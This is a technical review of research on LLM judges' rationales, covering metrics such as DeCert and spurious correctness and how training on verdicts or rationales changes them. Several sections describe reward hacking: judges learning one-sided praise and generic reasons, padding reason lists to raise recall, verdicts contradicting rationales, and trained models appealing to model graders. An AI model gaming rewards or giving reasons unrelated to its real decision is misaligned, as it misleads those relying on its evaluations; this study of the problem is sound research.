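Decision support measures whether a rationale's sound conclusions are enough to justify the verdict. For science and coding questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that answer A is better on correctness and following instructions but leaves the other two criteria unsettled. DeCert counts the unsettled criteria as wins for answer B, so decision support for A is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If the rationale had settled only correctness, decision support would be 0.40, and the unsettled criteria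 could reverse the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which keeps a high score on one from making up for a very low score on another. In an example from the paper, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gets 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and ends up with about five minutes. Qwen3-8B wrote two judgements that both correctly prefer A:

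| | Says that B's conversion is wrong | Says that B's "about 5 minutes" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall | 0.981 | 0.488 |

The second rationale favours A largely because of how A presents its calculation. Checking decision support can't reveal this problem, because the judge's assessments of the criteria do favour A. A verifier that checks soundness can find it, provided it gets the conversion right.

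To test the scores, Sun and colleagues edited 2,000 judgements and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the evidence with invented details | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Remove key issues that support the verdict | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Reverse the verdict but keep the rationale | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

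The scores do seem to measure different things. When the verdict is reversed, the soundness score almost never falls, while the decision support score nearly always does. But the overall score doesn't fall for about a third of the rationales with key issues removed. It also falls after some harmless edits, in 16.5% of cases when the researchers added a true advantage of the losing answer and in 20.5% when they added true but irrelevant details.

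Coverage is the weakest of the three because its list of issues is unreliable. On 500 human-annotated comparisons, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues that people had listed, and GPT-4o found 30%. The list is in effect a short reference that a model wrote without knowing the verdict. A judge that raises a valid issue missing from the list gets no coverage credit for it, so DeCert reduces the problem of valid alternative reasons but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues say that their scores don't establish faithfulness.

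### How far to trust the graders

All these measures depend on models to grade text, and the checks on those models are fairly limited. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared rationale consistency scores from two graders, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, and found almost perfect agreement ($R^2 = 0.983$). They also built a second benchmark from 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, and it ranked the judges in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85). These results suggest that the measure is stable but don't show that it is accurate, because two graders may make the same mistakes, and mistakes about individual reasons may cancel out in an average. The researchers also checked 93 of GPT-5's checklists by hand and found that they faithfully reflected what the annotators had written.

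Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's matching decisions directly with human ones, but only on 53 cases, all of them correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90. If 60% of the rationales matched, as Gemini's own grading suggests, a grader that passed every rationale would score 0.75. Gemini did clearly better than that, but the test can't show whether it favours its own rationales, because none were included. It also didn't test whether the references were good.

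In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges. So that no model graded itself, they used an eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to decide whether each rationale identified the relevant error or criterion instead of just restating the verdict. They checked this grader against human annotations of 120 rationales. However, two of the judges were older Claude models, so the grader might still favour rationales from its own model family. When judges evaluated answers, Mikhailov and colleagues found such favouritism in nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model.

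Graders do much worse when the question is broad. Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of why a request had been denied in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies them. A model's explanation mentions only the assets, so it is true, but a family that acted on it would be turned down again because of the home.

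Arunkumar had three LLMs each rate 2,800 such explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Most of the explanations did cite a true reason, so many of the high ratings were deserved. But the ratings hardly distinguished these explanations from the rest. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, was only 0.54 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50.

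Arunkumar asked three models whether acting on an explanation would work. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 at identifying the explanations that would, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. The more concrete question helped only when the grader was capable enough.

These explanations weren't judges' rationales, and the graders had to check them against written rules, but the result is still a reason to distrust any study that simply asks a model whether a rationale is correct. Matching a rationale to a specific list of reasons is probably easier, though judging whether those reasons are sufficient may not be, at least in specialised fields. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM graders' judgements with a legal expert's on whether rationales for human rights cases were sufficient. Agreement was fair at best, but with only 30 documents the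 figures are too uncertain to say much more.

### Why to compare rationales among correct verdicts

A measure that matches rationales to a reference will tend to rise with accuracy, even if the rationales behind correct verdicts don't improve. The fidelity score does this because it counts every wrong verdict as zero. Suppose 40% of a judge's correct verdicts have mismatched rationales, both before and after training. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the fidelity score rises from 36% to 48%.

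Rationale consistency doesn't require a correct verdict, but the human reasons mostly explain why the preferred answer won, so a judge that picks the other answer will usually argue the opposite. In another of Wang, Liu and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 preferred the answer that annotators had rejected, praised the speculation they had criticised, and scored 0%. A judge with the wrong verdict can still earn some credit, because a checklist can include faults in the winning answer, such as the missing "play in advance" message in the advertising example. If a judge gives half of the human reasons when its verdict is right and a tenth when it is wrong, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% raises its rationale consistency from 34% to 42%.

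DeCert's scores are also related to accuracy, but for a better reason. If a rationale's claims are true, cover everything important and support the verdict, then the verdict should be right. Even so, to decide which of two rationales is better, Sun and colleagues compare judgements with the same correct verdict.

The fairest way to compare the quality of two judges' reasons is therefore to look only at their correct verdicts. Spurious correctness and Li and colleagues' measure both do this. On a set of hard comparisons, Li and colleagues found that 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a good rationale, but only 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's did.

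But two judges may be right about different comparisons. Suppose judge P gets 60 easy comparisons right and gives a matching rationale for 39 of them, or 65%. Judge Q gets the same 60 right and gives a matching rationale for 42, or 70%. Q also gets 20 harder comparisons right, with matching rationales for 8. Q gives better reasons than P on the comparisons they share, but looks worse overall because its total rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Researchers can avoid this by comparing rationales only where both judges are right.

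## Whether better rationales go with more accurate verdicts

Training a judge on verdicts alone is less risky if good rationales and right verdicts go together. They could go together in several ways, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. More accurate judges might give better rationales. A single judge's verdicts might be more likely to be right when its rationales are good. Training that raises a judge's accuracy might also improve its rationales.

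### Comparing different judges

A toy model shows why the first link should exist. Suppose a judge either spots the real difference between two answers and is always right, or misses it and guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/a$ of its correct verdicts, which is 54% at 65% accuracy and 25% at 80% accuracy.

Real judges loosely follow this pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rationale consistency and accuracy generally rose together across 19 models. Lai and colleagues' results allow a stricter comparison, because spurious correctness is measured only on correct verdicts. More accurate judges tend to have fewer mismatched rationales behind their correct verdicts. Across 15 models that they tested but didn't train, the correlation between spurious correctness and accuracy is −0.77 on HelpSteer3, −0.70 on RewardBench 2 and −0.64 on the human votes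 in PPE. These figures exclude Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references and graded the matches.

But judges with nearly the same accuracy can differ enormously. These are some of Lai and colleagues' HelpSteer3 results, with the toy model's prediction in the last column:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 35% |
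| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1% | 32.9% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 32% |

A judge can do better than the prediction if the labels are debatable, since it may give sound reasons and still disagree with the annotators. RRM-32B does much worse than the prediction, so guessing alone can't explain its poor rationales. It must often pick the right answer using something other than the reference reasons, or fail to write those reasons down.

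Wang, Liu and colleagues found similar gaps within model families. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower, and Gemini 3 Flash trailed Gemini 3 Pro in the same way. They call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model behaves well in training to protect some other goal. However, nothing in their results suggests that o3-mini intends to deceive anyone.

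Turning on a model's reasoning can make its verdicts more accurate but its rationales worse, or the reverse. In Lai and colleagues' tests, reasoning slightly lowered GPT-5's accuracy, from 77.5% to 76.0%, but reduced its spurious correctness from 20.5% to 11.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.5% with reasoning, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 24.9% to 29.5%. Both patterns held on all three datasets.

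The correlation across models may therefore come mostly from general ability. A stronger model is better at both noticing errors and describing them, which would produce the correlation even if improving a judge's rationales didn't make its verdicts more accurate.

### Within a single judgement

The most direct evidence on whether a poor rationale is a sign of a wrong verdict comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators gave, and counted a critique as flawed if it missed too much of the annotators' core argument. Critiques with wrong verdicts were almost always flawed, but so were 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques with correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7B judge in the RM-R1 family.

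On mathematics problems, the same models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid working. A wrong method seldom produces the right number, whereas a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons. If all its wrong verdicts had flawed critiques, 1,000 comparisons would divide up roughly like this:

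| | Sound critique | Flawed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 607 | 214 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 179 |

The verdict would then always be right when the critique is sound, and right 54% of the time when it is flawed. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So when the critique misses the annotators' point, the verdict is little better than chance, much as the toy model assumes.

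This looks like a strong link, but part of it is built into the measure, since a critique that argues for the wrong answer can hardly match the annotators' reasons. And anyone using a judge on new answers has no annotators' reasons to compare with. They have to assess the critique on its own, which is much harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect:

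| Grader | Accuracy without human reasons | Accuracy with the core human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

With so few critiques, each figure could be off by ten points or more, but GPT-4o mini's 27% is still well below chance. The model probably accepted most of the flawed critiques, much as Arunkumar's graders accepted most explanations when asked if the reasons were correct. Arunkumar also checked whether graders favoured their own explanations, and found that leaving those out hardly changed the results.

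Other studies add little evidence on this question. Li, Liu and colleagues graded only rationales that came with correct verdicts, partly so that phrases like "Answer A is better" would refer to the correct answer. Their results therefore can't show whether bad rationales go with wrong verdicts.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) looked at individual cases in the related task of predicting rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. It reports that the quality of a model's reasoning carried "essentially no signal" about whether its prediction matched the court's. But the quality scores were so noisy that they could easily hide a real link. Human raters' agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LLM graders agreed with one another more (0.41), but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human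 score (0.16 to 0.33).

Wrong labels can also create a false link between rationale quality and verdict accuracy. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the question is what the date was 30 days before 12 August 2021. Answer 1 correctly gives 13 July, and answer 2 gives 12 July. Con-J chose answer 1 and praised its "correct date subtraction logic". But answer 2 is labelled as better, so the paper lists Con-J's verdict as incorrect, and GPT-4o gave the rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness. This sound judgement therefore appears in the data as a bad rationale with a wrong verdict.

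Evidence on single judgements is limited. A rationale that misses what careful annotators noticed is a reason to doubt the verdict, but none of these studies shows that a reader can reliably spot such an omission without the annotators' notes.

### Training that seemed to improve rationales

Ye and colleagues saved versions of Con-J during training, after 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgements. GPT-4o rated each version's rationales from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict. As Con-J's accuracy rose, its rationales became more correct on average, but also less consistent with its verdicts.

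The rise in the rationales' average correctness score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average covers right and wrong verdicts together. Suppose rationales average 4 out of 5 for right verdicts and 2 for wrong ones, both before and after training. If accuracy rises from 64% to 85%, roughly Con-J's gain in mathematics, the overall average rises from 3.28 to 3.70 even though the rationales in neither group have improved. Separate averages for right and wrong verdicts would show whether the rationales themselves got better.

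GPT-4o also rated the rationales without a reference, and this kind of grading did poorly in Wang, Wang and colleagues' test. Dropping the questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label was a sensible precaution, but it left the questions that were easier for GPT-4o, and the date example suggests that some errors remained.

The fall in consistency is harder to explain away. If Con-J had become more accurate only by reasoning better, its verdicts should have followed from its rationales at least as often as before. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the rationales because the labels cover only the verdict. DPO allows this, and Con-J's judgement on the soldiers problem is an example.

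Trivedi and colleagues asked people instead. Three annotators compared rationales from the self-rationalising judge with rationales from two other judges, on items from BiGGen Bench and from Feedback Bench, a test set by the Prometheus developers. The abstract gives a win rate of 62% over models trained only with SFT. This is the average of two quite different results:

| Self-rationalising judge against | Win rate |
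|---|---|
| The SFT judge it started from | 55% |
| The best-of-N judge, fine-tuned again on its own correct judgements | 69% |

The first row measures the effect of DPO, and its 55% win rate is close to an even split. About 400 independent comparisons would be needed for a 55% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%. The result in the second row may be due more to the weakness of the best-of-N judge's rationales than to DPO. That judge was about as accurate as the SFT judge, but its rationales lost far more often. Extra training on correct judgements may therefore have made its rationales less appealing without changing its accuracy much.

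These win rates also measure what readers like. DPO might have made the rationales longer or more confident, and readers may have preferred them for that reason.

### Training that made rationales worse

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with GRPO, using eight sampled judgements per comparison and two passes over the data. In the outcome-only version, the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the human label. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 comparisons and from 0.24 to 0.17 on the creative-writing set, which came from different annotators.

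Rationale consistency tends to rise automatically with accuracy, but here it fell while training rewarded correct verdicts. This result is therefore more convincing than Con-J's, where the reported improvement is in the same direction as the automatic effect.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 label the faults in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, increased the most, from 18% of reasons to 62%. Reasons that dealt only with style and claims that nobody could check against the answers also became more common. Before training, most reasons included something specific, such as where an error occurred. After training, more of them were like "the code has a logical error", with no location, or "Response B is more detailed".

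Their explanation is that counting characters or tracing code takes many tokens and earns no extra reward if a clue that takes fewer tokens gives the same verdict, so the judge drops these checks over many updates. This is plausible, though the two main findings may partly overlap. The HelpSteer3 checklists contain only faults, so some of the fall in score there may reflect the switch from criticism to praise. However, the creative-writing checklists also include strengths, and the score fell further on that set.

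Wang, Wang and colleagues noticed similar language in their own outcome-only judge. Its critiques contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a judge that also learned from human critiques, and it relied heavily on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging". They didn't compare it with the same model before this training, so its critiques may already have been generic.

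Lai and colleagues' outcome-only training, which used PPO, had different effects on two sizes of the same model family:

| Judge and test | Accuracy before → after | Spurious correctness before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, PPE human votes | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% |
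| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, PPE human votes | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% |

Outcome-only training made mismatched rationales clearly more common in the 14B judge on every test, while raising its accuracy by at most 1.4 points. In the 8B judge, the rate of mismatched rationales hardly changed, even on RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose by 6.5 points. The 14B judge had started with better rationales but lost most of that advantage, and after training the two judges had similar rates of spurious correctness.

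### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict probably comes from measuring rationales in four different ways: GPT-4o's correctness ratings, annotators' preferences, matches with human reasons, and matches with Gemini's references. One-sided praise could score well on the first two if it is true and reads well, but it would do badly on the other two. Con-J and the outcome-only GRPO judge might even have changed in the same direction. Scoring Con-J's five saved versions for rationale consistency, using only comparisons that all five got right, could test this.

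The training method may matter as well. DPO can only favour shortcuts that already appear in its fixed set of judgements. In online training, the judge can produce new shortcuts, and if one often gives the right verdict, training makes it more common in the next batch of judgements. The two methods can differ in this way and still produce similarly accurate judges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained the same models on the same preference data with DPO and with outcome-only GRPO, and the results were within 0.6 points of each other on average over seven tests. But no comparison so far isolates the effect of the method on rationales, because Con-J also used an older model, different data and a different grader.

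Model size is a weaker explanation on its own, since Lai and colleagues tested only two sizes. How much the judge still has to learn may matter more. Con-J's base model was barely better than chance in text creation and right 63% of the time in mathematics. A judge like that can earn more reward by noticing real errors. Qwen3-14B was already about as accurate as it would be after outcome-only training, so better checking could earn it little more reward, and its rationales could easily drift. On this view, outcome-only training helps rationales early and harms them later. This explanation fits most of these results, but it fits the 8B judge less well, because that judge became much more accurate on RewardBench 2 without any improvement in its rationales.

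Li, Wang and colleagues found some evidence that rationales and verdicts tend to improve together, but their judge with the worst rationales wasn't the least accurate. They trained a 12B judge with their full method and with four versions that each lacked a different part of it, then compared the rationales on cases that all five judges got right. The version trained with no reward for its rationales gave the worst ones, with 26% unreliable, compared with 17% for the full method. Yet it ranked third in accuracy, with an average of 68.2%. The full method averaged 70.3% and the least accurate version 66.7%.

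### Which judges are better at training other models

A developer who wants a judge to supply rewards may not care about rationales for their own sake, but would care if rationale quality predicted how well the judge trains another model.

Lai and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B with several different judges. For each prompt, the judge compared Qwen3-8B's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the reward was +1 if it rated Qwen3-8B's answer higher and −1 if it didn't. They then measured the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks. Two of the judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, are almost equally accurate, and rewards rose steadily with both. But the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on the benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

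Across all the judges, the fidelity score predicted the later benchmark average far better than accuracy did:

| Correlation with the trained model's average score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Judge's fidelity score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

These correlations appear to rest on only seven judges. With seven independent points, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so accuracy could be a good predictor or no predictor at all. The judges aren't independent either. Six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and the seventh is RRM-32B, the one whose trained model collapsed. Leaving out RRM-32B changes the picture:

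| Correlation without RRM-32B | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Judge's fidelity score | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better than accuracy, but the gap is now modest. The published contrast depends mostly on one judge, which had ordinary accuracy, bad rationales and a very poor result. That case is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but it isn't enough to establish a general rule.

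The six remaining judges show where the rest of the correlation comes from. One of the two averages on the right covers benchmarks with checkable answers (mathematics, science, code and precise instructions), and the other covers benchmarks that language models grade.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 fidelity | All eight | Five checkable | Three graded by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
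| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for rationales too | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, rewarded for rationales too | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

The two judges that learned to match reference rationales have the highest fidelity scores, produced the best models overall, and were the most accurate judges of their size on HelpSteer3. Among the other four, fidelity on HelpSteer3 is a weak predictor of how good the trained model is. At 14B, outcome-only training lowered the judge's fidelity but slightly improved the model it trained. At 8B, it raised fidelity but made the trained model slightly worse. These differences in the trained models are at most half a point, so they may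 be noise.

The type of benchmark matters even more. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.8 on the five checkable benchmarks before this training, and training with any of the judges lowered that score slightly. The untrained 8B judge lowered it least, though it had the lowest fidelity on HelpSteer3. On these benchmarks, a judge's HelpSteer3 fidelity has a correlation of only 0.32 with the trained model's score, and its accuracy 0.42. Fidelity predicts the score much better on benchmarks graded by language models, where its correlation is 0.84, compared with 0.67 for accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues found with their reasoning judges that a model can score well with such graders by learning to appeal to them.

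The training data and the tests also share a source of reference rationales, Gemini 3 Pro. A high fidelity score therefore partly reflects how closely a judge matches Gemini in which reasons it treats as important. That may be a good quality in a judge, but Lai and colleagues had no second source of references to distinguish it from sound reasoning in general.

Li, Wang and colleagues' results give more support to accuracy as a guide to how useful a judge is for training. They used four judges to train a 4B model, and the most accurate judge produced the best model while the least accurate produced the worst. The least accurate judge had been rewarded for rationale consistency, and it did slightly worse than the outcome-only judge on all three later tests. But it had only a fifth as much training data, because most of the comparisons came without human reasons, so this isn't a fair test of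 rationale consistency itself.

Training with a judge can also produce a better model for reasons unrelated to how accurate its verdicts are or how well its rationales support them. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. Training on the 0-to-10 scores produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's 0-to-10 scores were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Across both judge models, the rationales given with 0-to-10 scores also supported the verdicts less often in seven of eight settings.

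Tied scores are the likely explanation. GRPO trains on differences in reward between answers to the same question. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the scores don't show which of those six answers is best. Scoring from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. A somewhat less accurate judge that could tell more answers apart was often more useful.

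## Training on the quality of the rationale as well as the verdict

More accurate judges tend to give better rationales, but this may be only because stronger models are better at both. Researchers can test whether better rationales improve verdicts by training one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and rationales, then comparing their accuracy.

### Letting the judge grade its own rationales

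In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues tried a version of this as a variation on self-rationalisation. They had the judge rate each of its own judgements from 1 to 5, then used DPO to train it to prefer the higher-rated judgement in each pair. This judge scored 71% on RewardBench, compared with 75% for one trained on pairs chosen by the true scores.

The problem was that the rater favoured judgements that awarded high scores. Suppose an answer deserves a 2. One judgement gives it a 2 and names its errors, and another gives it a 4 and praises it. A rater with this bias prefers the second judgement, so DPO makes the judge more lenient. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that their fine-tuned judge couldn't evaluate judgements.

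This was a weak test of whether better rationales help, because the rating instructions covered the accuracy of the score as well as the quality of the rationale, and the ratings were poor. Even so, the judge did three points better than after SFT. Most later methods get information about good reasons from people or a stronger model.

### Rewarding the reasons that annotators gave

Wang, Liu and colleagues use the checklists of human reasons behind their rationale consistency measure as a training signal. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the rationale reward is the average precision of their matches with the annotators' reasons:

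$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The final reward is the product of the rationale reward and the verdict reward. In this invented example, the annotators gave four reasons and the judge gave five.

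| Which of the judge's reasons match | Verdict | Rationale reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Right | (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fourth and fifth | Right | (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.16 | 0.16 |
| First and second | Wrong | 0.50 | 0 |
| None | Right | 0 | 0 |

A right verdict with no matching reason scores no higher than a wrong verdict. The order of the reasons also affects the score, because a poor reason near the top lowers the precision of every match below it. But poor reasons after the last match don't lower the score, and training doesn't limit the number of reasons. A judge could therefore add guesses at the end in case one matches.

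Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on HelpSteer3, once with this reward and once with the verdict reward alone. They kept the rest of the training the same. The figures are percentages.

| Test | 14B, verdict only | 14B, both | 30B, verdict only | 30B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 55.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
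| JudgeBench, coding | 85.7 | 90.5 | 76.2 | 95.2 |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the gain at 14B is a little under three standard errors and the gain at 30B is about two. The coding gain at 30B is eight more correct verdicts out of 42. Still, both models improved overall on both tests, which contain different comparisons from the training data.

The rationales also improved, but much more on familiar material. Rationale consistency rose from 0.25 before training to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 comparisons, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing, where the main benefit was avoiding the decline that came with verdict-only training. One-sided praise, which verdict-only training had made much more common, almost disappeared.

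During training, the two kinds of judge earned nearly the same reward for matching the verdict labels, but the judge with better reasons did better on new comparisons. We would expect this if the verdict-only judge had learned shortcuts that worked on HelpSteer3 but less well elsewhere.

### Why rewarding the rationale alone failed

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried training on the rationale reward without the verdict reward. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

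In the soldiers problem, for example, the rationale "Answer 1 gets 1,400 metres where it should get 950" matches the annotators' reason and earns the full rationale reward, whichever answer the judge then chooses. GRPO applies the reward to every token in the judgement, including the verdict. If a good rationale ends with the wrong verdict, training makes that verdict more probable too, and no penalty counteracts this. Human checklists can also include faults in the winning answer, so a judge that learns to reproduce them may write a list that doesn't clearly favour either answer.

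Con-J had a related problem for the opposite reason. Its training rewarded only verdicts, and its rationales became less consistent with them. In both cases, training didn't directly reward consistency between the rationale and the verdict. Multiplying the two rewards encourages it somewhat, since a judgement needs both good reasons and a correct verdict to score well, but it still doesn't check that the verdict follows from the reasons.

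Other researchers have added similar safeguards. Li, Wang and colleagues give no credit for the rationale when the verdict is wrong, because they worry that such credit would disconnect the rationale from the verdict and invite reward hacking. Wang, Wang and colleagues do the same. They also score critiques by F1, which penalises unmatched points, instead of recall alone. Rewarding only recall tends to lead to reward hacking, because a judge can raise its recall by making more points.

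### Requiring both parts to pass

R-Align, from Lai and colleagues, uses a stricter rule. Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference rationale for every training comparison. After the judge writes its judgement, a program checks the verdict, and GPT-OSS-120B checks whether the rationale identifies the deciding factors in the reference. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Running Gemini throughout training would have cost too much, so Lai and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, whose decisions agreed with Gemini's better than those of the three Qwen3 models they tried.

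The table compares R-Align with verdict-only training on the same comparisons. The last column gives the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references.

| Judge and test | Accuracy, verdict only → R-Align | Fidelity score, verdict only → R-Align | Gemini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 40.4 → 47.8 | 78.1 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 66.1 → 70.3 | 92.0 |
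| 8B, PPE human votes | 63.7 → 63.6 | 33.5 → 41.4 | 62.7 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 40.1 → 54.0 | 78.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 62.5 → 78.5 | 92.0 |
| 14B, PPE human votes | 65.7 → 65.7 | 35.6 → 48.1 | 62.7 |

The rationales came much closer to the references, but accuracy rose by less than a point in five of the six rows. On HelpSteer3, fidelity rose by 14 points and accuracy by only 0.8, a smaller gain than we would expect if better rationales reliably produced better verdicts. Part of the explanation may be that HelpSteer3 leaves little room for improvement, since even the most accurate model Lai and colleagues tested agreed with its labels only 79.9% of the time.

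The only large gain in accuracy was the 14B judge's on RewardBench 2, which brought it exactly level with Gemini. Accuracy didn't improve on the PPE votes, where the judges were already more accurate than Gemini. Six results are too few to establish a pattern, and the 8B judge gained almost nothing on HelpSteer3 despite Gemini's five-point lead. But the results fit the idea that R-Align transfers some of Gemini's ability to judge, and that it improves verdicts mainly where Gemini is more accurate than the judge being trained.

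### Comparing correct judgements with each other

DPO can train on rationale quality more directly, because a developer can choose pairs in which both verdicts are correct. Sun and colleagues do this in DeCert.

For each of about 12,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, they collect eight judgements, five from Qwen3-8B and three from GPT-4o. Each judgement receives a quality score $Q$ from 0 to 1, based on soundness, coverage and decision support. They combine this with the verdict:

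$$\text{total} = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

Here $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Any correct judgement scores at least 0.67 and any wrong one at most 0.33, so a good rationale can never lift a wrong verdict above a right one. What happens next depends on the eight verdicts:

- If some are right and some wrong, the judgement with the highest total becomes the preferred one and the judgement with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
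- If all are right, the judgements with the highest and lowest quality scores form a pair, provided the scores differ by more than 0.25.
- If all are wrong, Sun and colleagues drop the comparison.

The two judgements in the light-travel example make a valid pair because their quality scores differ by almost 0.5. Verdict-only training can't use this pair because the verdicts are the same.

The full training set has about 8,000 pairs, of which about 3,000 come from comparisons where every verdict was right. Before DPO, the judge goes through SFT on about 10,000 of the highest-scoring judgements.

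Sun and colleagues added the 3,000 pairs to verdict-only training of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gain is only 12 pairs out of 350 and could be chance, but the RM-Bench gain is substantial.

The rationales also improved on a measure that DeCert doesn't train on. Their average precision against human reasons rose from 0.206 before training to 0.221 after training without the extra pairs and 0.262 with them. Conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported general claims that an answer was correct fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

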